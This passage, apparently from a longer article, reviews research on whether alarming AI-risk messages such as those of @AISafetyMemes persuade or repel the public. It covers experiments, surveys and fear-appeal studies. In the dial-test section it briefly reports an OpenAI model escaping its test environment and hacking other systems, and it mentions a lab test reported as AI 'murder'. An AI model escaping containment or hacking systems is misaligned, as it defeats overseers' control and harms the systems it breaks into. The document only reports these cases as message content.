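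Sober wording can also fail with outsiders. Wennerberg thought Hubinger had announced his estimate of the extinction risk as if it were "a fun little factoid". He complained that Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, had surrounded his estimate with paragraphs of dry qualifications. Shlegeris put the chance that AI would end or wreck ordinary people's lives within a year at perhaps 20%. Wennerberg credited Stop AI, whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", with at least making the point clearly.

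## What evidence is there that alarming messages persuade or repel people?

Wennerberg's preference for a blunt poster and just_browsing's irritation with Kat Woods's memes are each one reader's reaction. To find out how a message affects people in general, researchers would have to measure how many people it reached, how many paid attention, whether it changed their beliefs about AI, whether they trusted the messenger afterward, and whether they did anything as a result. The results may conflict, since a frightening post could persuade a reader that AI is dangerous and also make that reader distrust whoever wrote it.

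No published study appears to have measured whether @AISafetyMemes persuades or repels people, so the evidence about the account is indirect. Research on AI-risk messages in general has barely begun. According to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest movements, proposed a set of experiments, arguing that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilize people around AI governance. Social Change Lab was seeking funding and so had a reason to say this, but there are indeed few relevant experiments.

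### Reach and attention

Reach is the easiest of these to measure, and frightening material can achieve it. Drew Spartz's retitled "murder" video drew 10 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that ControlAI's own YouTube channel collected just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and early 2026. The single collaboration ControlAI paid for drew 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

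ControlAI's figures are weak evidence about tone, because it was paying for audiences that other people had spent years building. Spartz's case is closer to a test of wording, since he changed the title of an existing video. But it is a single video, and he told the story to fellow content creators, a setting where speakers tend not to dwell on frightening titles that failed.

Neither case shows that anyone changed their mind. A view count includes people who already agreed, people who came to laugh and people who left after a minute. Some who clicked on "murder" may have felt cheated when they learned that the scene was a laboratory test. To show persuasion, a researcher would need to know what viewers believed beforehand and what similar people who never saw the video believe now.

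Google searches offer some evidence about whether attention lasts. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that very few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. They acknowledge that search data are a crude proxy, because searches jump with the news. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research says that strangers in bars and airports usually want to hear more when he tells them "I think we might all die." But they can question him and judge his manner, which nobody can do with an anonymous post.

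### Belief

The largest experiments on belief tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. They then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter.

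Extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about a fifteenth of the scale's range. When participants in the third study answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, too small to rule out chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

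Concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall, and in the first study it rose slightly. The only result supporting the distraction argument came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not appear in the third and largest study. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

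This evidence counts against critics such as Tenbarge and Bender insofar as they mean ordinary readers. It doesn't settle whether extinction talk diverts funders, experts and regulators, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A survey respondent can worry about many risks at once, but a senator can hold only a limited number of hearings, so hearings on extinction could leave fewer for other risks.

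For the dispute over tone, the more serious limit is that Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite every headline in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. The experiments therefore tested the claim only in a sober newspaper style, and they don't show what capital letters and a monster would add. They also measured the effect of a single exposure, whereas the account's followers see its posts for months.

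A smaller experiment did vary the emotional appeal. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles explaining how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. One article covered only the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

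The fearful article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, which partly offset the effect of the fear. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, though the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance.

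This study is the closest to a direct test of the dispute between Ngo and Simeon, and it partly supports each of them. Alarm changed opinions but made the message somewhat less credible. The evidence is weak, though. The study's author warned that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, and a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that some other feature of the writing could therefore have produced the differences. The hopeful article differed in its facts as well as its mood. The credibility ratings also concerned only one article, so they can't show whether readers would come to doubt the whole AI safety movement, as Ngo feared.

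Some kinds of alarm seem to work better than others. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories about statistics did, and how vivid readers found the stories explained the difference. Memes are designed to be vivid, but extinction has no single identifiable victim, which is perhaps why the "murder" title did so well.

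Stressing urgency was less effective. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some survey respondents that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, and told others 2030 or 2060. Those given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Nobody has shown that the same holds for warnings about extinction. If it does, saying that extinction is near may add little to the warning, and the predicted date could turn out to be wrong.

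### Priorities and action

The case against leading with extinction is stronger when judged by what people will act on. The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranked at the bottom of the public's concerns about AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. AI itself ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a concern.

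Seismic's staff then helped test actual messages in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, with three messages on each of six themes. Respondents picked the messages most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

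This method ranks messages, so one has to come last even if they all work. It also relies on people's guesses about their own behavior. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, and a poorly written extinction message could have done the same for its theme. The test found that theme mattered more than framing. If that is right, the account's critics and defenders may both focus too much on its style, since a calm message about extinction would also do worse than an ordinary one about jobs.

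Social Change Lab came closer to measuring behavior in a March 2026 experiment, in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. The lab scored how willing they were to act on each harm. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a tech founder on the Effective Altruism Forum. The scores are presumably relative to the highest one, so 14 doesn't mean 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which shows that reading about AI's harms can lead people to take at least a small action.

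The essay finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is uneven because joining a march can take far longer than signing a petition. Neighbors of a data center also have a local decision to influence, unlike people who fear extinction. But ControlAI's team of three used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Similarly, the influence of an account followed by senior AI researchers might depend more on who reads it than on how many people do.

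Other polls complicate the claim that the public is unconcerned about extinction. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. People can easily tell a pollster that doom is likely without considering it a more pressing concern than their rent. Australians surveyed for Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put jobs, privacy and criminal misuse at the top of their concerns.

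All these surveys predate Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, which pushed AI up the public's agenda within a week, so the ranking may have changed. But many people still seem to worry about AI without making it a priority. In late November, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast but did not yet consider the issue extremely important.

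Warnings of catastrophe may also work better at the end of a message than at the beginning. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions moment by moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all the groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophe. A post that jumps from a news item to Skynet leaves out the beginning of that sequence. However, focus groups are too small to establish how the wider public would react.

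Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, but they admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Campaigners who share MIRI's goals and believe that only a worldwide shutdown will do can reasonably prefer to call for one, even though that message is less popular.

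### Fear needs something to do

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they face. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect that would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something and that it would work, and when it recommended something people need to do only once. The analysis found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

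Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages do badly because reminders of death make people defensive, so that they dismiss the message. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and the explanation fits poorly with the Oxford experiment, in which the most frightening article raised perceived risk the most. People seem able to accept the danger, but they may see nothing they can do about it.

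Most fear-appeal research concerns health, where a frightened person can usually act alone, by quitting smoking or getting tested. People can't protect themselves from a misaligned AI by changing their habits; they have to act politically, and their success depends on millions of strangers. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

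By that standard the account's posts look incomplete. Neither "RETIREMENT. INTERVIEWS." nor a remark about Skynet gives readers anything to do. The pause symbol in the display name indicates a policy, but a reader who supports it still has to find out whom to write to or what to join. The account even jokes about the omission in its profile, where the plan is missing its second step. ControlAI has promoted a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which is at least as lurid as anything quoted from the account but promises a remedy. A defender could say that the account supplies the alarm and leaves the remedy to groups like ControlAI, but that works only for readers who come across both.

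### Radical flanks

Simeon had asked what research says about radical flanks, the extreme wings of movements. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate faction and a more radical one in the same movement. The researchers described the moderates the same way each time and varied the radicals' methods and aims.

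When the radicals used extreme tactics that most people dislike, such as property destruction or violence, participants supported the moderates more. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more easily. Extreme aims did not have this effect.

Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a study that presented British adults with real news articles about disruptive protests. The team drew 100 articles at random from two years of mainstream coverage, favoring those with more readers. The effects on attitudes toward the environment were mixed but mostly favorable.

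Neither result is likely to apply to a meme account. Posting in capital letters isn't a radical tactic in the way that smashing a window is. The account is extreme because of its message and its goal of halting frontier AI, which resemble the radical aims that made no difference in the experiments. The contrast also depends on people seeing two distinct factions. Simpson and his colleagues described both to their participants, but someone scrolling through X may never have heard of a moderate one.

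Finally, these studies measured support for groups and causes, whereas Ngo worried about whether people would believe the next warning. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may well seem reasonable next to a shoggoth meme. But a listener who has decided that everyone in the field exaggerates could still treat that 10% as 1%, and none of these experiments would have detected it.
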